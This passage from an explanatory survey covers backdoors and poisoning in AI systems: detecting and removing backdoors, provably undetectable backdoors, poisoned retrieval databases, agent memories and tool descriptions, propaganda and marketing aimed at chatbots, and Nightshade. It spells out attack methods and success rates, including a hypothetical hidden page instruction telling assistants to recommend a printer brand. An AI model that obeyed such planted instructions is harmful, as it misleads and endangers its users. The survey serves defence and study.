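*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main ways of detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has similar models for comparison, but the signs of a backdoor become too faint to detect in large ones. Trigger reconstruction needs far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

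A detector that worked in one domain often failed in another. Teams moving from images to text could keep the general idea but had to redo much of the work. Microsoft's detector, like any other tested on one kind of model, may therefore not work on other kinds.

The programme left two large problems open. Its removal methods could reduce the danger, but a defender couldn't be sure that nothing remained. For large language models, Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection is obsolete and would take too much computing power, because there are so many possible inputs and because ideas or conversational context can serve as triggers. Microsoft's scanner, which appeared less than two weeks after the report, avoids searching every possible input when the trigger is a fixed string, but triggers based on ideas or context remain a problem.

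### Pruning and unlearning

Pruning removes a backdoor by switching off the neurons that respond to the trigger. Wang and colleagues ranked neurons by how much more strongly they responded to pictures with the rebuilt trigger than to clean pictures, then set the outputs of the top ones to zero. In the traffic-sign model, the top 1% of neurons were enough to activate the backdoor, but the researchers had to prune nearly 30% of the layer to disable it because other neurons could also activate it. This lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. Pruning a different layer worked better. In the four models with ordinary poisoning, it cut the attack's success rate below 1% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

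Pruning depends on rebuilding the trigger well. In one of the two models where the rebuilt trigger looked nothing like the original, pruning 30% of the neurons cut the rebuilt trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the original still worked 87.3% of the time. An inspector who had only the rebuilt trigger to test with would have thought the repair had succeeded.

A network's response to a trigger can also be spread over several parts. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Suppressing other features stopped it. Removing the features that activate on the trigger may therefore leave the triggered behavior in place.

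Unlearning trains the model to give correct answers when the trigger is present. Wang and colleagues took 10% of the clean training data for most models, added the rebuilt trigger to a fifth of those pictures, kept the correct labels and trained for one pass. They compared this with further training on clean pictures alone:

| Model | Attack success before | After clean training alone | After unlearning |
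|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.9% | 93.4% | 0.6% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 95.7% | 0.1% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.2% | 95.1% | 6.7% |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.0% | 93.3% | 6.1% |
| Faces, retrained neurons, square trigger | 99.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| Faces, retrained neurons, watermark trigger | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Clean training hardly affected the four backdoors that came from poisoned data, since clean pictures never show the trigger. It worked on the last two, probably because those backdoors depend on a few finely adjusted neurons that any further training disturbs. Zhan and colleagues used much longer clean fine-tuning to remove most of the backdoors from their programming agents, so the results don't conflict.

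One round of unlearning removes one trigger. When Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers for the same class of traffic sign, they had to repeat the search and repair three times before each trigger worked less than 5% of the time.

An attacker may be able to find new triggers even if only one was planted. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (March 2026), Abad, Franch and colleagues repaired image classifiers with two published methods and then searched for other ways to set off the payload. They first measured the average shift that the original trigger causes in the network's internal activations. They then changed the pixels of each test picture step by step to shift the activations in the same direction and make the network choose the attacker's class. After one repair method, the original trigger worked 8–21% of the time and the new changes 74–87%. After the other, the figures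 were 7–10% and 63–85%. The paper's introduction gives the figure as "over 90%", which is higher than either result.

These results show that a low success rate for the known trigger is weak evidence of a successful repair. It is less clear that the new changes use the old backdoor, because such searches can also fool networks that nobody has poisoned. Abad and colleagues also allowed fairly large changes, up to 32 on a scale of 255 in their main tests. They attribute the effect to the backdoor because the changes follow the same internal direction as the trigger, but running the same search on clean networks and comparing the success rates would be a more convincing test. An attacker would also need the network's parameters and a separate calculation for every picture, which is much harder than putting a sticker on a sign.

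Some methods try to remove backdoors from language models without knowing the trigger. *Backdoor Collapse* (2026) plants additional backdoors with known triggers, which draws the unknown backdoor towards them inside the model. It then trains the model to answer normally when it sees the known triggers, which weakens the unknown backdoor too. The average attack success rate fell to 4.41%, and accuracy on ordinary tasks changed by at most 0.5%. Other triggers might still work despite the low average, a concern that Abad and colleagues raise.

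### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A good enough attacker could evade all these methods, and under certain conditions this is mathematically certain. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaginary bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell applicants a small change to their application that guarantees approval, such as a few cents' difference in the amount.

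The first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can compute a short code for any message, and anyone can check the code, but nobody without the key can produce a valid one. The company builds a checker into the model $h$:

$\tilde h(x)=\begin{cases} y_a & \text{if the last digits of } x \text{ are a valid signature for the rest}\\ h(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$

The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ. Seeing some triggered applications wouldn't help it make another. But this protects the backdoor only if the bank can do nothing except submit applications. If the bank can read the parameters, it might notice the signature checker.

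The second construction survives even that. It rests on four premises:

1. The attacker supplies the random numbers used in training, though the data and the training method may be entirely honest.
2. The model is of a particular simple type. The main proof is for random Fourier features, a method that passes the data through randomly chosen waves and trains only a simple classifier on the results. A similar proof covers networks with one hidden layer of random neurons.
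3. A certain mathematical problem is too hard to solve in a reasonable time. For the main proof, it is a problem related to lattices, which cryptographers also use to build codes.
4. The inspector has only a reasonable amount of computing time.

The attacker draws the "random" numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Anyone who could tell the resulting model from a clean one could also solve the hard problem. So if the premises hold, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even one that uses all the parameters and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the same can be done with other popular training methods.

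The first premise rules out someone who can only publish web pages or submit examples. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that data poisoning could be undetectable in this sense, citing the success of spectral signatures. Qi and colleagues have since got poison past spectral signatures, which weakens that reason but is still far from evading every possible detector.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that if an attacker can use labelled examples to teach a model a secret rule for what counts as a trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor won't work on new inputs.

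Kaneko tested this on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers to learn from, the attacker's models recognised the rule with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's with 85–93%. Under the hard rule, which used a weighted sum with secret weights, both sides scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

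This result assumes the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, and getting those is usually the hardest part. In another test, Kaneko obtained the examples with an existing trigger-reconstruction method. That worked when the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings, but mostly failed with ten. The proof covers only attacks in which the secret affects the labels, so it does not apply to clean-label attacks.

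### When a backdoor looks like an ordinary feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes a limit on detection that applies even when the attacker controls only the data. It treats a backdoor as a feature in the training set, such as a coloured square, that goes together with a label. Ordinary data contains many such features. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a standard classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes another classifier more likely to label it "deer", though nobody poisoned either dataset.

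An attacker can also choose a trigger that looks natural. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto training pictures of cats and left the labels correct. The trained model then tended to classify other pictures as cats when they added a hat. A dataset with many cats in hats could equally have come from people who dress up their cats. An inspector can't tell from the dataset which explanation is right without assuming something about the data or the attack.

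Every detector therefore relies on some assumption, and an attacker can try to violate it. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, so an attacker could use a larger one, such as a hat. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning that adding an example with the trigger changes the model more than adding one with any other feature. If that is false, some natural feature would make an even better trigger, and they argue that a defence would then have no basis for singling out the planted one.

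Inspectors of finished models, like people who screen training data, have difficulty telling planted weaknesses from natural ones. Neural Cleanse's airplane is an example, and TrojAI's researchers found many "natural Trojans", such as models that rely on grass to recognise cows. Someone investigating sabotage needs to know whether the weakness was planted. Someone who only wants a safe model may want to repair it either way, although antlers are good evidence of a deer, and a model that ignored them would be worse at recognising deer.

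### Removal without detection

A defender might be able to remove even an undetectable backdoor. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs without your having to find them first. In their approach, the defender never runs the model directly on the input that the attacker may have prepared.

Suppose a model is supposed to multiply a number by 3 and keep the last two digits, and an attacker has corrupted its output for 17. The defender picks a random number, say 60, and runs the model on 60 and on $17+60=77$. The model returns 80 and 31. Subtracting gives $31-80=-49$, and adding 100 to bring this back into range gives 51, which is the correct output for 17 because $3\times17=51$. Each input is random on its own, so if the attacker has corrupted 1% of inputs, the chance that at least one of the two is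 corrupted is at most 2%. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

This defence works whether the attacker poisoned the data, edited the parameters or tampered with the random numbers, and the defender doesn't need to see inside the model. But the model must be accurate on most ordinary inputs, and the true answers must follow a pattern that lets the defender combine several answers into one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for answers close to a linear formula or a polynomial, and for some yes-or-no rules, such as small decision trees. Nobody knows a comparable formula for recognising a stop sign or answering a question in English, so the idea is promising, but there is no working method yet for the models that most attackers would want to poison.

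## Poisoned documents, memories and tools

Many AI products combine a trained model with documents to look up, notes from earlier sessions and tools to use. An attacker who tampers with any of these can change the product's behaviour without changing the model's parameters. Security researchers now often call this poisoning too. Retraining or repairing the model does not remove false information stored outside it.

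"Poisoning" already had a similar meaning in computing. A cache stores copies of data that a computer is likely to need again. In cache poisoning, an attacker gets a false entry into the cache, and the computer later treats it as valid. If the cache records which network address belongs to which website, a false entry can send visitors to the attacker's site. This involves no training, and clearing the cache removes the false entry.

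### Documents that a model looks up

In retrieval, software fetches documents related to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. A program called a retriever converts the question and every stored text into lists of numbers, then picks the few texts whose numbers are closest to the question's.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, identify two conditions that a planted text must meet. The retriever has to fetch it, and it has to steer the model to the attacker's answer. For a single planted text, the chance of success is

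$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{fetched}) \times P(\text{steers} \mid \text{fetched})$

The two conditions can conflict. The retriever will almost certainly fetch a copy of the question, but a copy contains no false answer. A convincing false passage may be worded too differently from the question to be fetched. Zou and colleagues built each planted text from the question followed by a short false passage written by a language model.

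They planted five texts for each of 100 questions. Their attacker couldn't read the database or query either the retriever or the model. With Google's PaLM 2 answering, the attack success rate was 97% in a database of 2.7 million texts, 99% in one of 5.2 million and 91% in one of 8.8 million. Tests on the smallest database show why a planted text needs both parts:

| Planted text | Share of fetched texts that were planted | Attack success rate |
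|---|---|---|
| A copy of the question | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage | 48% | 69% |
| The question and the false passage | 96% | 97% |

The attack worked with five texts, only about 0.0002% of that database, because the retriever gave the model just five texts per question and nearly all of them were the attacker's. When Zou and colleagues fetched 50 texts instead, about a tenth of them planted, the success rate in the database of 5.2 million texts fell from 99% to 41%. An attacker could respond by planting more texts.

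Ordinary tests would probably miss the attack. The retriever fetched a planted text for 3 of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and no answer changed.

The other defences Zou and colleagues tried did little. Rewording each question before searching lowered the attack's success rate from 97% to 87%. Removing duplicate texts had no effect, because the language model had worded each false passage differently. A filter for improbable text could catch most of the false passages only by also flagging a large share of the clean texts.

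Zou and colleagues themselves inserted the texts into the databases. For Wikipedia, they relied on Carlini and colleagues' estimate of how often malicious edits would get into a snapshot. A company's private files are harder to reach, and an attacker might need help from an insider.

Adding accurate documents helps much more here than adding clean data did against backdoors planted in pretraining. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the attack with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and it succeeded 62% of the time. When they added texts that answered the targeted questions correctly, the success rate fell to 11% with a medium number of these texts and 3% with a large number. In the original database, the retriever usually found only one correct text per question, which left room for planted ones. An attack designed to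 get the most out of each planted text remained more effective, with its success rate falling from 88% to 50% and then 20%.

This protection depends on having many good sources. A company may have just one document about its refund policy, so a false version would have only that document to compete with.

Zhang and colleagues also compared seven defences. The best, TrustRAG, filters out suspicious texts and has the model resolve conflicts among the rest. It cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 62% to 5% and raised the share of correct answers from 27% to 68%. The researchers still consider current defences inadequate, which seems harsh based on this test alone.

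But TrustRAG's apparent performance depends heavily on how researchers count successful attacks. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested a version of it on 100 questions with one planted text each. They first counted an attack as successful if the answer contained the attacker's false claim. By that measure, TrustRAG prevented 20 successes and introduced 20 new ones, so the total stayed at 60. When they read the 20 new answers, they found that 14 mentioned the false claim only to question or reject it. They then used a language model to judge whether each answer endorsed the claim, and counted 35 successes without the defence and 11 with it. The judge was unsure about another nine or ten answers in each case.

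Detection also depends on the number of planted texts. Dahal and Xiong found that a detector based on retrieval scores stopped 59 of 60 otherwise successful attacks when one fetched text was planted, but none when five were. With five planted texts, there were probably no clean texts left to compare them with. Screening training data by internal activations has a similar weakness.

### Notes saved between sessions

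A model has no record of earlier sessions unless software keeps one for it. Microsoft (2026) describes what assistants now save: personal preferences, details of past projects, and standing instructions such as "always respond formally". Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the process in two steps:

$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$

Before each session, the agent's software searches its saved memory for notes relevant to the user's request and adds them to the model's input. After the session, it updates the memory using a record of what happened, which includes any web pages or emails the agent read. A hostile email can therefore become a saved note, which the software may fetch long after the email is gone.

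Early attacks assumed that the attacker could write directly to an agent's memory. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted examples of bad behaviour in the memories or databases of a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent that handled health records. They also searched for a trigger phrase that would make any request containing it resemble the planted examples rather than ordinary requests. When the trigger appears, the driving agent might fetch examples of a sudden stop and imitate them. Otherwise it works almost normally, much as a model with a backdoor would, although the attack involves no training.

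The abstract gives an average success rate above 80%, but according to the introduction, the agents fetched the planted examples 82% of the time and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time. The 63% figure is the better measure of the danger. Together, the two figures in the introduction imply that fetched examples steered the agent in roughly three cases out of four. An attacker must both write to the memory and get the trigger into a user's request.

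Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, removed both requirements. Their attacker is an ordinary user who can only send requests and read the replies. The agent saves past requests with the reasoning it used, and later consults similar ones as examples. In a medical case, the attacker asks about one patient and adds text suggesting that this patient's data is now filed under another. The agent uses this suggestion in its reasoning, and the software saves the exchange. The attacker repeats this with less and less added text, until the saved request looks ordinary but the saved reasoning still points to the wrong patient. Someone who later asks for the first patient's prescription may get the second patient's.

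On average, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and the attack worked on 76.8% of the victims' requests. But the attack depended on the agent keeping a single memory for all its users. Dong and colleagues say this is common and cite a ChatGPT setting called "Improve the model for everyone". That is a poor example, because the setting covers the use of conversations for training and doesn't put one person's notes into another person's chats. If each user has a separate memory, the attacker would first have to take over the victim's account or find another way into that memory.

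A hostile document is one such way. Yang and colleagues tested it on five memory systems, using 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. In each sequence, the attacker only added text to one result that a tool returned, such as the contents of an email. All five were susceptible, though to very different degrees. Tailoring the text to a particular memory system raised the attack's success rate by about 2% to 31%.

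Yang and colleagues also describe how a poisoned note can spread. If an agent fetches the note and acts on it, the software may save a record of that action, which becomes a second poisoned note. If each session that uses the original note had a one-in-five chance of creating a copy, the chance that no copy exists after ten such sessions would be $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. Deleting the original would then usually leave at least one copy behind. Searching for its exact words might miss the copies, because some memory systems summarise or rewrite what they save.

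Companies have already tried to plant such notes. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens an assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft found that some of these requests also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. In 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, its researchers found 50 different requests with such instructions from 31 companies, in industries that included health and finance. All of them came from real businesses rather than criminals. Free software makes the buttons easy to add.

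Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how many people clicked or how often an assistant saved the note. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

### Instructions in a tool's description

An agent learns about a tool from a description that the tool's supplier wrote. The software puts this description into the model's input, and the model may follow any instructions in it. A dishonest supplier could describe a weather tool accurately and add an instruction to include private information in every query. The agent reads the descriptions of all its tools before choosing one, so an instruction in the weather tool's description could change how the agent uses its email tool, even if it never uses the weather tool.

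Users may never see a tool's description, and the supplier can change it after they have approved the tool. A product can guard against this by showing users the full description, keeping a copy of the version they approved, and asking for approval again if it changes.

The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. Its March 2025 revision lets suppliers label a tool with properties, such as whether it only reads data. Under the standard, software makers should not trust these labels unless they trust the supplier, and they should get the user's consent before a tool runs. The protocol can't enforce these rules, so a user's safety depends on whether the product follows them.

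Disconnecting a malicious tool removes its description. It doesn't stop a legitimate email tool from returning a malicious message, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments, because anyone can send an email.

### How these attacks compare with poisoned training data

| | Training data | Stored documents | Memory | Tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's parameters | The texts that the system can fetch | The saved notes | The text that explains a tool |
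| Who is affected | Everyone who uses the model or a product built on it | People whose questions fetch the document | Usually one user, or everyone if the memory is shared | People who connect the tool |
| How long it lasts | Until further training removes it, if it does | Until someone removes the document or better ones displace it | Until someone removes the note and its copies | Until someone corrects the description or disconnects the tool |
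| Whether deletion cures it | No, once the model has trained on it | Yes, for future answers | Yes, if no copies remain | Yes, unless the agent saved the instruction elsewhere |
| Where to look for it | The dataset, the model's behaviour and its internal activations | The database and the texts fetched for a bad answer | The list of notes and the record of when each was saved | The description, its earlier versions and the agent's actions |

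The most important difference between poisoned documents and poisoned training data is how hard they are to fix. An administrator who finds a false document in a company's database can delete it and get better answers the same day, but Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived three stages of training on clean data.

Poisoning is also easier to investigate when it is outside the model's parameters. If the software records which documents and notes it fetched for each answer, an investigator can read the text that caused a bad answer, whereas poisoned parameters contain no such text.

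Some attacks combine the two. In the attack by Hu and colleagues, a web page containing a rare string triggers the backdoor. Deleting that page stops one attack, but the backdoor remains in the model, and another page with the same string can trigger it. The payload also fetches and runs a script from the attacker's website, so the attacker can change what the backdoor does by rewriting the script, without changing the model again.

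### One page, three outcomes

Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction for AI assistants to recommend a certain brand of printer. When an assistant reads the page to summarise it, the instruction can affect only that conversation, unless the assistant saves the recommendation to its memory. A saved recommendation can also affect the user's later conversations until someone deletes it.

A developer might also include the page in a training set. One page would probably have no effect, since even Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor needed more than 100 documents. If enough similar pages did change the model, the recommendation could reach every user, and deleting the pages would no longer help. Even then, the page's owner may not have meant to poison the training data, only to influence assistants that visited the page.

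NIST's definition requires training, so it covers only the page in the training set. NIST classifies hostile text as indirect prompt injection when a finished model reads it. According to Respan's paraphrase, OWASP's 2026 entry on poisoning also covers data that a system retrieves or reuses, which includes the saved page. The page that an assistant reads once could arguably count too, but it fits better under OWASP's separate category of prompt injection.

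MITRE, a nonprofit that maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classifies the steps of an attack separately. In Microsoft's account of the summary buttons, the instruction in the link is prompt injection and the saved note is memory poisoning. This approach also fits the printer example, where the same sentence can begin as an injection and become a lasting note.

The argument for calling all these attacks "poisoning" is that they exploit stored data that a system later trusts, as cache poisoning does. A security team has to ask who can write to a training set, a document database or a memory, and how entries are checked. Someone who has been getting biased advice for months also has little reason to care whether the bias came from the model's parameters or its stored notes.

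The argument against calling these attacks data poisoning is that they need different fixes from corrupted training data. Zou and colleagues call their attack "knowledge corruption" and point out that most defences against data poisoning don't apply to it, because it doesn't change the training data. Zhang and colleagues, who tested the same attack, do call it data poisoning. A name that includes the affected store, such as "memory poisoning", avoids most of the confusion because it shows where to make the repair. "Data poisoning" is more useful if it means only corrupted training data.

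### Defences while the system is in use

Some defences limit the damage whether the cause is in the parameters, a document, a memory or a tool. The most dependable is least privilege, giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. Hu and colleagues' backdoor is useless to the attacker if the agent can't download and run programs. The same restriction would block that action if the instructions came from a hostile document. However, least privilege can't prevent a false answer or a biased recommendation, because an assistant needs no special permission to write text.

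A product can also ask the user to confirm risky actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to new recipients. Asking about every action would weaken this protection. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, the user will approve harmless requests for about 200 days on average before a malicious one arrives. By then, few people will still read the requests carefully. The software, rather than the model, should write the confirmation request and show the exact action, because a poisoned model could describe a payment to the attacker as a routine transfer.

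Source labels record where each piece of text came from, so the software can treat a web page as information and the user's message as an instruction. Microsoft says its assistants separate the two this way. Labels are most likely to fail in memory. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email claiming that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. If the software saves this as a preference without recording that it came from an email, the next session will treat it as the user's own wish. The label therefore has to stay with the saved preference through every summary and rewrite.

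Labels also work better if software enforces them than if the model merely reads them. When Dahal and Xiong added an instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence, the number of answers that endorsed the false claim rose from 35 to 61 out of 100 in the test with one planted text. A rule outside the model could instead block any payment whose account number came only from an email. No label will catch a false statement in a normally reliable source, such as a Wikipedia article that someone has just altered.

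Memory review lets people inspect and delete what an assistant has saved. Microsoft's Copilot shows users a list of saved notes, and they can delete single notes or turn the memory feature off. Microsoft advises people to delete notes they don't remember creating, and to consider clearing the memory after clicking a suspicious link. Review is most useful when the list is short and shows where each note came from. Otherwise, a note that calls a company a trusted source may look like something the user asked for. When users share a memory, the operator has to review it. Review by users would not have stopped Dong and colleagues' attack, because the victims had no reason to inspect records that a stranger's requests had created.

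## Poisoning for propaganda, marketing and protest

When journalists, marketers and activists speak of poisoning AI, they usually mean publishing something online to change chatbots' answers or the pictures that image generators produce. Some of this material could reach a training set, as planted web comments could. But it can also change an answer without any training, if a chatbot finds it in a web search. News reports often don't distinguish between material used in training and material found in a search.

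### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a collection of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in bulk. Some of the sites seem to have very few readers. DW, the German broadcaster, cites about 1,000 visitors a month for these, compared with more than 14.4 million visits for RT, Russia's state-controlled international news channel. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, researchers from the American Sunlight Project suggest that the network's intended audience may be AI systems, a practice they call "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model).

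In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), which reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. It also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who had told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows that propagandists had the idea, but not that it worked. Sadeghi and Blachez also write that the network's 3.6 million articles from 2024 are now part of the output of Western AI systems, but an audit of 15 claims can't show that.

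### Two audits with different questions

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots in April 2025 and found a much lower rate, with 5% of answers supporting a false claim (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025).

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, three prompts for each | 13 questions, 32 answers to each |
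| Example | "Why did Zelenskyy ban Truth Social?" | "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" |
| Total answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported the false claim | 33.55% | 5% |

Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025) is the source for NewsGuard's wording of the example. Zelensky had not banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. Asking why he did presupposes the ban, so a chatbot has to contradict the user to answer correctly. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked for a yes or no. NewsGuard's test isn't unfair, since people who have heard a rumour do ask leading questions, but it measures something closer to the worst case.

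The wording may not explain the whole gap. Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its scoring rules, and for including in its count some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. According to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*, NewsGuard also withheld the results for individual chatbots, which makes a direct comparison impossible. Neither figure measures how often ordinary users encounter this propaganda, because both teams asked only about false claims they already knew of.

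Alyukov and colleagues attribute their results to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches for something only one site has covered is likely to find that site. Three of their questions were about well-known claims that major media had debunked, and none of the 96 answers to them cited a Pravda site. The chatbots cited one in 14 of 160 answers about NewsGuard's claims and in 20 of 160 answers about details found only in Pravda stories.

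This explains the citations better than it explains the false answers. Only four of the 21 false answers cited a Pravda link as support. Google's Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 and never cited the network.

A propagandist can also combine grooming with data voids by choosing subjects because nobody else has written about them. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, describes earlier research on this tactic. Alyukov and colleagues think the network is unlikely to be using it, because the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But its owners could still hope that chatbots will repeat whatever they publish.

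### Live search or training

Neither audit shows that training on the network's articles changed a model. Both teams tested finished chatbots, and Alyukov and colleagues chose ones connected to search engines and asked them for links. NewsGuard's summary refers to "retrieved data". A better test would ask each model the same questions with search turned off, and compare its answers with those of a model trained on the same data without the network's pages.

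*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, addresses training more directly. It found the network's content in Common Crawl, a web archive used in many training sets, and reports further signs that language models have absorbed that content. DFRLab considers the network "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of certain models.

A page in Common Crawl must still pass a developer's filters, and those used for Olmo 3 kept only about 1.2% of documents. If a crawler stored all 3.6 million articles from 2024, the articles averaged 500 tokens, and 1.2% of them survived filtering, about 22 million tokens would remain, or 0.0004% of a training set of 6 trillion. That is less than half the smallest dose in the experiments with false claims about vaccines and companies. But if nobody else has written about a claim, the surviving articles could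 be the only ones on the subject, so data voids may matter in training too.

The other recent evidence comes from *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026), which reported in July 2026 that researchers had found mainstream chatbots still citing such material. A citation normally means that the chatbot found the page in a search, so these findings don't show an effect of training either.

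### Content written for chatbots to recommend

Companies also try to get chatbots to repeat their claims. Marketers call this AI-engine optimisation, or AEO, after search-engine optimisation, the older practice of writing pages to rank high in search results.

In 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said that companies selling these products had been secretly posting there so that chatbots would pick up the posts, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-written summary, states that the campaign distorts chatbots' answers. The moderators' complaint is good evidence that companies made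 these posts, but weaker evidence that the posts changed what chatbots say.

Such posts could plausibly work. A researcher explains in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that many AI systems treat text worded like the user's question as more accurate. Zou and colleagues exploited a similar weakness by putting the question itself into each planted text.

Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. Despite the title, the chatbots probably found the ranking through live search rather than training, because developers don't normally retrain and release a large model within a day.

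Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University quoted in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), says that whether such work is poisoning or a brand campaign depends on your perspective. Whether the material is deceptive is a firmer test. A manufacturer improves chatbots' answers by publishing accurate specifications in plain language, but makes them worse, and misleads human readers too, if it invents a ranking or has its staff pose as satisfied customers. Posts that are true but one-sided are harder to classify when there are so many that they crowd out other opinions.

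The four conditions for data poisoning don't clearly separate it from optimisation. A company that publishes an honest manual, hoping future models will learn from it, intends an effect, controls the data, and may well change what the models answer. NIST's definition excludes the manual only because it requires an adversary, and whether a marketer counts as one is a judgement about whose interests the content harms.

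### Nightshade

Some artists use poisoning to discourage developers from training on their work. Nightshade, a program from the University of Chicago, slightly alters a picture so that an image generator trained on it learns to associate a word with the wrong kind of image. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nightshade* that even a huge dataset contains relatively few pictures of any one thing. In a public dataset of 600 million captioned pictures, only 0.049% of the captions mention dragons. To change what a generator draws for "dragon", the poison has to outweigh the pictures of dragons and closely related things, but not the whole dataset.

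To make the word "dog" produce cats, the method has three steps:

1. Choose captions that are clearly about dogs, together with their real pictures.
2. Have an existing image generator produce typical pictures of cats.
3. Change each dog picture slightly so that its internal features resemble those of a cat picture.

The last step is a form of the feature collision used against image classifiers, with a set limit on how visible the change can be. A person sees a correctly captioned picture of a dog, but training on it links the word "dog" to the features of a cat.

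Shan and colleagues compared this with simply giving pictures false captions. They counted a success when a separate classifier did not recognise the requested subject in the generated picture, which happened less than 8% of the time with clean models:

| Attack | Clean training data | Poisoned pictures per subject | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False captions | 1 million pictures, new model | 500 | 77% |
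| False captions | 1 million pictures, new model | 1,000 | 92% |
| False captions | 100,000 pictures, update of existing models | 750 | 85% |
| Nightshade | 100,000 pictures, update of Stable Diffusion XL | 100 | 85% |
| Nightshade | 100,000 pictures, update of Stable Diffusion XL | 200 | 91–96% in different tests |

The well-known figure of 100 pictures comes from a small update to an existing model. When Shan and colleagues trained models from scratch, the number needed stayed at about 2% of the number of clean pictures on the subject. They estimate that the original training data for the existing models had an average of 986,000 clean pictures per subject, so poisoning such a model from the start would take about 20,000 pictures at the same rate. Unlike a backdoor with a rare trigger, Nightshade has to compete with clean data on the same subject.

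The damage also spreads to related words. With 100 poisoned pictures, the success rate was 76% for the words closest in meaning to the target and 5% for the most distant ones. When the researchers poisoned 250 subjects with 100 pictures each, the model produced poor pictures even for unrelated requests. But those 25,000 pictures made up a fifth of the training data, and a fifth of a dataset of 600 million would be 120 million.

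Artists downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. The downloads show demand for protection, but not how many altered pictures developers collected or whether any commercial image generator learned from them.

### Stripping the protection

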